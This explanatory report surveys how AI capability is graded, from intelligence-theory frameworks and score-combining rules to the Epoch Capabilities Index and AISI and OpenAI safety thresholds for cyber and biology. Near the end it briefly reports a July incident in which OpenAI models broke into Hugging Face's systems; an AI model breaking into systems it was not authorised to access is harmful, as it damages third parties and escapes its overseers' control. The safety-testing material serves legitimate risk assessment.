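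A correlation between verbal and spatial ability can also explain the weaker correlations between the verbal and spatial tests. If the two abilities correlate at 0.5, vocabulary and mental rotation should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36, which fits those weaker correlations. People with high verbal ability tend to have high spatial ability too, and psychologists explain this with a more general ability above both. Repeating this analysis with many tests and groups of people produced the CHC hierarchy.

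Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. They note that almost all major intelligence tests given to individuals came to follow it, openly or implicitly, between the late 1990s and the 2000s. Their co-author Kevin McGrew helped develop the theory.

Factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary from person to person. If everybody could recognise a chair equally well, a chair-recognition test would give everyone the same score and reveal no factor. A theory of how people differ may therefore miss things that all people can do and a machine can't.

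### Testing the ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad components, and for each they list narrower abilities and the kinds of task that reveal them:

| Component | Examples of what a tester checks |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; naming the Big Five personality traits |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage; writing clear, well-organised prose |
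| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on earlier guesses |
| Working memory | Updating a list of digits through several operations; answering questions about a film |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the gist of a story; keeping to one user's preferences over time without reminders |
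| Long-term memory retrieval | Thinking of several solutions to a practical problem; not inventing facts |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is missing from an object; producing a short video |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech; keeping a musical beat |
| Speed | Reading quickly with full understanding; reacting to a signal |

Each component is split into narrow abilities because a model can pass a broad task by an indirect route. For example, a model may seem to remember last week's conversation because its software pastes the whole transcript into the prompt. Once there were too many transcripts to paste, it would seem to forget. Testing the narrow abilities one at a time is meant to expose such substitutes.

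Each component is worth 10 points, which the paper divides among the narrower abilities. General knowledge, for instance, has two points each for common sense, science, social science, history and culture. The paper presents the ten scores as a profile and also adds them up to a single percentage. GPT-5, the newest model graded, earned all 10 points for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage.

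A tester takes the description of an ability, tries the system on suitable tasks and judges whether it can do them, with help from the best existing tests. Unlike a benchmark, the scheme has no fixed set of questions. The authors consider this more robust than a dataset, because developers can't so easily train a system on questions that a tester has yet to write. But the grades are less consistent, because one tester may be stricter than another about what counts as an adequate answer on the Congress of Vienna.

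The human standard is looser still, because a system can be graded against a "well-educated adult" without anyone measuring a group of such adults on the same tasks. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite *A Definition of AGI* among earlier efforts when they criticize existing work for lacking robust comparisons with people and missing parts of human cognition.

### Google DeepMind's faculties and testing protocol

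Burnell and colleagues published their alternative in March 2026. They also divide cognition into ten abilities, but they draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought as well as test scores. Such evidence can separate abilities that tend to go together in healthy people. It suggests, for example, that learning a skill by practice is distinct from learning facts.

Eight of the ten faculties are basic building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine these eight.

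The proposed method grades a system in three stages. First, testers give it a wide range of tasks for every faculty. The tasks should stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the faculty being tested.

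In the second stage, a sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The tools can change what a task measures. For example, a question about a historical event tests memory if nobody can look up the answer, but if a system can search the internet, it tests only how well the system searches.

In the third stage, testers calculate the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten results as a profile. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some real situations. One above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match nearly everyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions, since no sample captures the full range of human ability.

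The authors' caution is reasonable because in a sample of 200 people, the 99th percentile depends on the two best performers, and replacing them could change it a lot. They considered comparing systems with the single best person but decided against it because the uncertainty would be harder to estimate.

A high percentile is also not an expert grade as Morris and colleagues define it, because the sample consists of ordinary adults. Burnell and colleagues ask whether a system has the general abilities of a person and leave specialist work to other tests.

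So far the protocol has produced no measured profiles. The three profiles in the paper are hypothetical because good private tests for several faculties didn't exist when the authors wrote it.

### The contest to build the missing tests

To fill some of the gaps, Google DeepMind ran a benchmark-building contest with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions. It covered learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties for which Burnell and colleagues thought existing tests were weakest. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build a benchmark. Prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

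*Optimizer Benchmark* was an entry for executive functions in a contest whose purpose its creator explains in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026). Ordinary benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, so a system may score well by solving new problems or by recognising old ones.

NoCode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reported that critics had called one grand-prize winner "blatant AI slop", meaning careless machine-written work. The site covers software tools and was repeating other people's accusations, so this is weak evidence about the entry and weaker evidence about the contest. Even if an AI system wrote the benchmark, its value for grading depends on whether it isolates the faculty it is supposed to test, and a person can get that wrong too.

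A month is also a short time to build a psychological test. The contest announcement invited entrants to try their benchmarks on leading AI models but didn't require them to collect human scores. Without human scores, a benchmark can rank models but can't place them on the human distribution, which the protocol requires.

Google and Kaggle launched a separate benchmark in November 2026. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary questions in text and images, covering 20 capabilities instead of the ten faculties. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model answers such questions, and slight variations on them, correctly every time. Consistency matters because, as Burnell and colleagues note, the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task.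 A system that is right nine times in ten may deserve a lower grade than a single successful attempt would suggest.

### What each framework leaves out

The OECD's domains, the CHC components and the DeepMind faculties overlap a good deal, but some abilities get a grade of their own in one framework and hardly appear in another:

| Ability | OECD | *A Definition of AGI* | Burnell and colleagues |
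|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and handling objects | Two of nine scales | Left out | One entry under generation |
| Touch | Part of manipulation | Left out | Mentioned, without details |
| Social ability | Own scale | Understanding other minds, under reasoning | Own faculty |
| Judging one's own knowledge | Own scale | No component; avoiding invented facts comes closest | Own faculty |
| Creativity | Own scale | Producing ideas quickly, under retrieval | No faculty; covered by flexibility, knowledge and problem solving |
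| Speed | Part of some level descriptions | Own component | Measured separately from the faculties |

The largest difference is physical skill, which Hendrycks and colleagues exclude because they want to grade thinking, not the hardware a system uses to sense and move. A system with no body could therefore get full marks and still fail the kitchen test proposed by Gary Marcus, one of their co-authors.

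Mental and physical abilities are hard to separate cleanly. *A Definition of AGI* includes tests of how well a system distinguishes sounds and how fast it moves a mouse pointer, and both depend partly on equipment. The OECD describes object manipulation as a combination of movement, perception and the thinking needed to plan an action and correct it along the way. A robot with excellent motors may still crush an egg because it judges poorly when to stop squeezing.

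Burnell and colleagues separate choosing an action from carrying it out, using the example of a tennis player who always knows the best shot but can't hit it. In their scheme, judging the shot would come under faculties such as reasoning, and hitting it under generation, which includes control of a body or a robot among many other abilities. They leave touch, smell and the sense of temperature out of the detailed list because it isn't clear how much these matter for intelligence, though they say all three could help a system that cooks or works in a factory.

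How much a physical weakness would lower a grade depends on the weights, which are not fixed. The generation faculty has four parts: text, audio, action and thought. Action has three: controlling a body, operating a computer and using tools. If every part counted equally, controlling a body would make up one-twelfth of generation. A system with no body could lose that twelfth and still beat most people on generation as a whole. On the OECD's scales, it would be at the bottom in manipulation and robotic intelligence, and it would lose marks in social interaction, where having a body also counts.

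Leaving this out of the narrower frameworks makes little difference for an office job, but for a care home or a building site, only the OECD's profile would show an employer that an AI system lacks the most important ability.

### Whether human categories fit machines

All of these categories come from studying people, but AI systems develop differently. They first learn from enormous quantities of text, which they can read without vision. Burnell and colleagues concede much of this objection. They think some aspects of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and they are certain that AI systems will develop abilities their list doesn't cover. Some systems already have such abilities, including generating images directly and perceiving distance with lasers. Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and expect to revise it.

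Their main defence is that, like Morris and colleagues, they grade what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside. A person and a model may remember a name in different ways, but a tester can still check whether each remembers it. They therefore don't divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, which they regard as features of the human brain that may have no equivalent in an AI system. Instead, they test whether a system keeps track of information over time, and for how long.

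Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory along human lines. Three of their ten components are working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval, so 30 of the 100 points depend on a distinction that Burnell and colleagues consider doubtful for machines. Current models do have something like this distinction. A model's input can hold a conversation for a while, and its training has given it a large stock of knowledge, but it may have no good way of moving new information from one to the other. But if developers build systems with a single memory for everything, the three components could end up measuring the same thing.

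The justification for building scales from human abilities is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to use those abilities as a checklist. A system that can't plan or learn lacks something people have, and the gap is worth knowing about even if the system would never have developed planning the way a child does.

The OECD's reason is more practical, since it wants a scale that stays fixed as AI improves. It is also considering adding abilities that go beyond anything people can do. Its creativity experts suggest that machine creativity may eventually need to be measured on different dimensions from those psychologists use for people.

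These replies work less well when a grader wants to infer an ability from a short test. A psychologist can use a ten-minute vocabulary test to estimate the rest of a person's verbal ability because thousands of earlier test-takers showed that the two go together. Those results came from people, so they don't show that the same is true of AI systems. A model might define every word in the dictionary correctly and still misread a simple instruction. To justify using a short test this way, graders would have to give many AI systems both the short test and a much fuller one, and check that the scores rise and fall together.

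## Combining domain grades into one grade

Testing a system in ten domains produces ten scores, but most readers want one grade. The rule for combining the scores can hide a weakness or let it determine the whole grade. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) are a good test of such rules because they are so uneven. Newer models have overtaken both models in the table, but the arithmetic still applies. A score of 100 means that the model matches a well-educated adult in that domain.

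| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |

Three simple rules give three different verdicts on GPT-5:

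| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Verdict on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 27 | 57 | More than halfway to human level, and twice as good as GPT-4 |
| Weakest domain | 0 | 0 | Not general, and no closer to it than GPT-4 |
| Domains at 90 or above | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Strong in knowledge, writing and mathematics only |

Hendrycks and colleagues use the plain average, so a point in one domain counts as much as a point in any other. A system that scored 57 in every domain would get the same grade as GPT-5, although it would be much worse at mathematics and, unlike GPT-5, could remember what it learned last week. An employer who saw only the overall grade couldn't tell the two systems apart.

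The weakest-domain rule exposes the memory problem but ignores the other nine domains, so a developer could raise them all to 100 and the grade would still be 0. Counting strong domains depends on the cut-off, since lowering it from 90 to 60 would raise GPT-5's count from three to five. The three domains that pass at 90 aren't expert grades either, because the standard is an educated adult, not a specialist.

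### Penalising an uneven profile

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) looks for a rule between the average and the minimum. Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs lasting storage, so strength in mathematics can't make up for having no memory.

The measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the formula is:

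M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

At *p* = 1 the formula gives the plain average. At *p* = 0 it is undefined, so the geometric mean is used instead, which for ten scores is the tenth root of their product. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 10 divided by the sum of 1/*s* over the ten scores. Low scores count more as *p* decreases. Scores of 90 and 10 have a plain average of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18, whereas two scores of 50 give 50 under all three.

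Fourati averages the results over every exponent *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula replaces scores of zero with 0.000001, on a scale where 1 is the adult standard. GPT-5's ten scores then give 57 at *p* = 1, 49 at *p* = 0.5, 15 at *p* = 0 and nearly 0 at *p* = −1, and the average over the whole range is about 23. Fourati reports 24 for GPT-5, starting from a published total of 58 instead of 57, and 7 for GPT-4.

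That 23 depends heavily on the floor, because GPT-5 has a zero. Changing only its score for memory storage shows how much:

| Memory storage | Plain average | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (counted as 0.0001) | 57 | 23 |
| 1 | 57 | 36 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 |

Raising the memory score from 0 to 1 adds 13 points to the overall score, and raising it from 1 to 30 adds another 18. No memory test is precise enough to distinguish a score of 0.0001 from a score of 1, so the overall score is least reliable for the profiles it is meant to expose. It works better when every domain score is clearly above zero.

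Fourati offers some outside support, noting that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, are closer to its grade of 24 than to its 58. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on the puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the grade and the puzzle scores measure different things and the match depends on how hard the puzzles are.

Fourati also makes a more useful point: the ten domain scores are themselves averages, so they can hide weaknesses too. GPT-5's 60 for auditory processing combines 100 for recognising speech and 67 for its own voice with zeros for rhythm, musical judgement and distinguishing the sounds within words. Its 70 for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Adaptation is close to what other frameworks call learning from a few examples, and it is worth one point in the total of 100.

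Fourati also applied the formula to 17 benchmarks from Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The model's plain average was 72, and its coherence-based score was 67. Its lowest benchmark score was 23, and none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model retains what it learns from one session to the next, so these results don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as balanced as GPT-5.

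### Worst cases and the weight of the body

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025), a theoretical paper that grades no actual systems, proposes a still stricter rule. It groups sets of tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and scores each family by the system's worst result on any set within it. To reach a level, a system must pass that level's threshold in every family and still pass when the mix of tests changes somewhat.

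The parts of each domain in *A Definition of AGI* can stand in for Chojecki's sets of tests, although they are more varied than the rule assumes. GPT-5 would keep its 100s in mathematics and in reading and writing, and would get 50 for general knowledge because of its score on culture. The other seven domains would fall to 0, since each contains at least one part on which GPT-5 scored 0. The average of the ten would be 25.

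Grading a system by its worst result suits a safety-critical job, where one bad failure matters more than many successes. But it also tends to lower the grade as testers add more test sets, even if the system is the same. Suppose a system's true ability is 80% on every test set in a family, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 5 points. The worst result will average about 76% with three sets and about 72% with ten. A fair threshold would have to account for the number of test sets.

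All of these rules combine only the listed domains, and *A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical skill. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gives it half the weight. Its generality score averages a system's marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 in four cognitive domains (quantitative knowledge, reasoning, vision and language), then averages the result with a single score for sensing and moving. The paper applies this score to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur covers three of the four cognitive domains and has no body, so it gets 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375. Without a body, a language model can score at most 0.5.

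If physical skill were added to GPT-5's ten domains with a score of 0, the effect would depend on its weight. As an eleventh equal domain, it would lower the average from 57 to 52. With half the total weight, it would lower the average to 28.5. Da Pelo and colleagues justify their choice of weight by the importance of the body in human thought, and they want to judge how well a system models the human mind, not how useful it is. They checked whether their overall verdict on Centaur held when they changed several other weights by 30%, but they didn't vary this one. A care home might reasonably give physical skill more than half the weight, and a law firm might give it none.

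### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The rules so far require every system to have a score in each domain on a fixed list, but developers test different models on different benchmarks, and old benchmarks saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, deals with both problems by estimating one number for each model from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports results for 264 models.

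The method resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it, models that took several benchmarks reveal how difficult those benchmarks are relative to one another. If model A took only an easy test and model C only a hard one, a model B that took both connects them. Epoch AI represents each benchmark by an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score at each level of capability:

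expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with an ECI of 150, 160 and 170 should score about 50%, 88% and 98%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and the same slope, they should score about 5%, 27% and 73%. The gap between the two stronger models grows from about 10 points to about 46, so harder benchmarks can continue the scale when an easier one saturates.

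Before fitting the curves, Epoch AI adjusts multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It takes each model's best result on each benchmark and leaves out models with fewer than four results. The numbers are arbitrary, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no human reference group, so an ECI of 160 doesn't correspond to any human level.

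According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released that April, held the previous record of 161.7.

Small gaps on the index mean little. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Equal gaps may not represent equal gains in ability either, because the assumptions of the statistical model determine the spacing of the scores. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

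### Why benchmark scores rise together

Putting 59 benchmarks on one scale makes sense only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and Epoch AI found that they do. The median correlation between two benchmarks' rankings of the models they share was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

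Other researchers have measured how much of the variation in scores a single factor can account for. They look for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models, a method called principal component analysis. In tests of people, Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share at 40–60%. The results for AI systems vary:

| Analysis | Data | Share of variation |
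|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks behind an early version of the ECI | About 50% |
| Ilić and Gignac, as cited by Krakauer | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | About 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Krakauer, after removing the trend over time | The same | 77% |

The last two rows differ because newer models are better at nearly everything. If a developer improves its models' mathematics and vision every year through separate work, the two scores will still rise together. After removing this trend, a model that is better than expected for its release date in one subject is usually also better than expected in the others, at least on Krakauer's five benchmarks.

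Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, though Krakauer accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm the change. After the common factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, with an average of −0.24. This average is weak evidence of specialisation, because when five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, each model's remaining scores must nearly cancel out, which forces the average correlation to about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative, namely competition mathematics with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with short coding tasks.

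Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a weaker second factor in its data. Models that scored high on it were good at operating software and carrying out multi-step tasks, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence the name. The essay considers two explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the essay treats the second factor as slight evidence for the contingent one, because Anthropic's focus on coding hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

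### What a common factor can miss

A model's scores can differ widely between domains even when the domains share a very strong common factor, because correlation measures whether scores move together, not how high they are. Suppose three models score 50%, 70% and 90% on a written test and 1%, 3% and 5% on a laundry-folding test. The two tests correlate perfectly, yet the best model fails 95% of the laundry test.

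A domain in which every system fails, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 both did on memory storage, has no effect on the common factor, just as a test that everybody passes reveals no factor in people. A domain that nobody tests has no effect either. The 59 benchmarks behind the ECI include PIQA, which asks written questions about everyday physical situations, and VPCT, a set of visual physics puzzles, but none requires controlling a robot. A model's ECI could therefore keep rising while its ability to control a robot stayed the same.

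The choice of benchmarks may also explain why earlier studies disagree on the number of factors, finding one, two or three. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, the main reason is that they tested different generations of models on sets of benchmarks too narrow to represent the full range of cognitive tasks.

Epoch AI's essay suggests telling the deep world from the contingent one by testing models on something unusual that developers haven't trained them for and seeing whether the scores follow the general factor. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

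## Expert tiers in safety testing

Safety testers grade each risky ability separately rather than averaging across domains, because a model that is harmless in nine domains and dangerous in a tenth is still dangerous. Some grades come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government created in 2023 to test advanced models. Others come from the companies that build the models and have promised to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels.

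### Four tiers of cyber task

Most of AISI's shorter hacking tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers according to the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from mid-2026, gives the tiers for a set of 70 tasks used to compare models over time:

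| Tier | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little knowledge of security, as a data analyst might have | 18 |
| Apprentice | Roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models succeeded at apprentice tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023, and the best models reached 50% two years later. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. The news site The Decoder gives the same model success rates of roughly 95% on non-expert tasks and about 85% on apprentice tasks.

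The drop from 85% to 73% probably understates how much harder the expert tasks are, because Mythos Preview could use up to 50 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt at an expert task, compared with 2.5 million for the two lower tiers. The rise from 50% to 85% on apprentice tasks is also uncertain. The 2025 report describes an apprentice as someone with less than a year's experience, so the two figures may not cover the same tasks.

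Here, "expert" describes the task, while on a percentile scale it describes how a score compares with other people's. AISI published the 73% success rate without a rate for human experts on the same tasks. A specialist with ten years' experience might solve nearly all of them in the same conditions, or only half, since few people are equally good at breaking cryptography and taking apart unfamiliar software.

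AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that testers timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From these times, AISI calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes of an expert's work. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Even with the smaller token allowance, both succeeded almost every time on the six longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more. With a larger allowance, they failed so rarely that AISI couldn't calculate a length. About a year after a model first solved an expert task, the test could barely measure the best models.

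Even the expert tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether a model can combine skills, AISI built simulated company networks. Taking over one of them requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. The networks have no defenders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

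The AI security company Irregular uses a different set of tiers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, solved 63% of the Easy tasks, up from 14% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none of the seven Elite tasks. A tier's name therefore has meaning only in relation to its tasks, since a model far more capable than any from early 2025 can still fail more than a third of the tasks Irregular calls Easy.

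### Specialists in biology and chemistry

AISI measures people more directly in biology and chemistry. It wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, on experimental design, laboratory technique and general knowledge, and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience. AISI reports that they scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology specialists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher, or about 61% against the specialists' 38%. On questions about why an experiment had failed, specialists scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms.

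The human scores are probably low because the questions are so broad, and few biologists know every area of biology. A model that scores 61% beats a typical specialist over the whole range, but a virologist might still beat it on virology. Other AI models marked many of the answers, and AISI says it is still working on how to check their marking.

### Thresholds in company policy

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety policy with capability thresholds, the levels that trigger added safeguards. Each company chooses its own wording, so a grade under one policy does not automatically match a grade under another.

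OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI chose them because each offers a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, in the sense that nobody could do it with the tools of about 2021, and immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability as well. Each domain has two thresholds:

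| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what 2021's tools offered, that lets them create a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
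| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs strong protection against misuse before OpenAI releases it, and tighter security around the model itself. For self-improvement, High requires only the tighter security. At Critical, safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is developing the model, and the text calls for a halt to development until the company has specified those safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

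This version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the framework as the foundation. OpenAI still applied the 2025 thresholds when it released Astra.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the policy gives no details of the tests and had not yet specified a response to Critical. The missing test details matter more to outsiders, who cannot tell from the policy what score would put a model at High. OpenAI explains this separately for each model, in the report it publishes at release.

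### Expert answers and help for novices

People use "expert-level" to make two different claims about a model. One is that it performs like an expert, which a tester can check by giving the same questions to the model and to specialists. The other is that it gives a novice what only experts could do before, and this depends on the novice as well as the model. OpenAI's High threshold in biology makes a claim about novices. The four tests that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports for that threshold compare the model with experts:

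| Test | Human standard | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems (322 questions) | 31%: about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published lab procedures (108) | 54%: 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41% | 45% |
| Hands-on knowledge (60) | 80%: the experts' most common answers | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures (156) | 36%: 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48% | 63% |

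OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra passes two of the four tests on the raw scores and three on the adjusted scores. The difference comes from refusals on 16 of the 60 questions about hands-on knowledge. The human standards are also uncertain, since the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the scores of two or three of them.

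OpenAI links these scores to novices through the hypothesis that learning practical laboratory skills is one of the main obstacles for a would-be attacker. If so, a model that solves practical problems as well as an expert could remove the obstacle. But the novice also has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, recognise a good answer and carry it out, so a model could pass all four tests and still help a novice very little. A model that fails the tests could also help a lot, because a beginner can learn a great deal from a teacher who is well below the top of the profession.

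Only a trial with novices can show whether a model makes them more likely to succeed, and the trial needs a control group. If 30 out of 100 novices succeed with a model's help, some of the 30 might have succeeded with a search engine and a textbook. Comparing heavy users of the model with light users doesn't solve this problem. In AISI's laboratory studies, novices who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed, but determined people may both ask more questions and do better anyway. Random assignment leaves such differences between the groups to chance.

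AISI ran one trial with a comparison group on the writing of laboratory plans. Non-experts wrote a plan for a difficult procedure in virology, some with the help of leading AI models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a model, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is not the same as being 4.7 times as likely to succeed. The practical difference depends on how many people succeed without a model:

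| Success with the internet only | Success with a model, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Range implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 24–47% |
| 30% | 67% | 55–77% |
| 50% | 82% | 74–89% |

The effect is large in every row. Even at the low end of the interval, a group that would have succeeded 10% of the time succeeds more than 20% of the time.

However, the trial tested planning, not the laboratory work needed to carry out a plan. AISI scores plans written by models alone out of ten, where a score below five means an essential component is missing, and it has confirmed some of the better plans in a real laboratory. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Without a figure for novices who had no model, this is weaker evidence that models help than the planning trial.

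The choice of control group also affects how much a model appears to help. AISI's control group used the internet as it was during the trial, while OpenAI's threshold refers to the tools of 2021. The older baseline is useful because it includes cumulative gains. If each new model were compared only with the help already available, a series of small improvements could take novices a long way without any single model crossing the threshold. A trial against the present-day internet will tend to find less help than one against the 2021 baseline.

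### Acting on incomplete evidence

OpenAI is treating Astra as High in biology as a precaution, without waiting for a decisive trial. According to the model's system card, further laboratory trials with novices could change that conclusion.

The cybersecurity grade went through a similar stage. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began monitoring every use of the model with tools and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Work that met them continued, although the 2025 policy refers to halting development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training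 run on hold. This was partly a response to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

By 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, its assessment had changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets". The strongest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's security experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to break into the official one. It also took over a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

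Other evidence was less clear. Astra got full marks on one public benchmark, but OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, remembered a different one and used that. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The threshold also requires success against "many" such systems, and OpenAI's policy doesn't say how many that is, so the company had to make a judgement.

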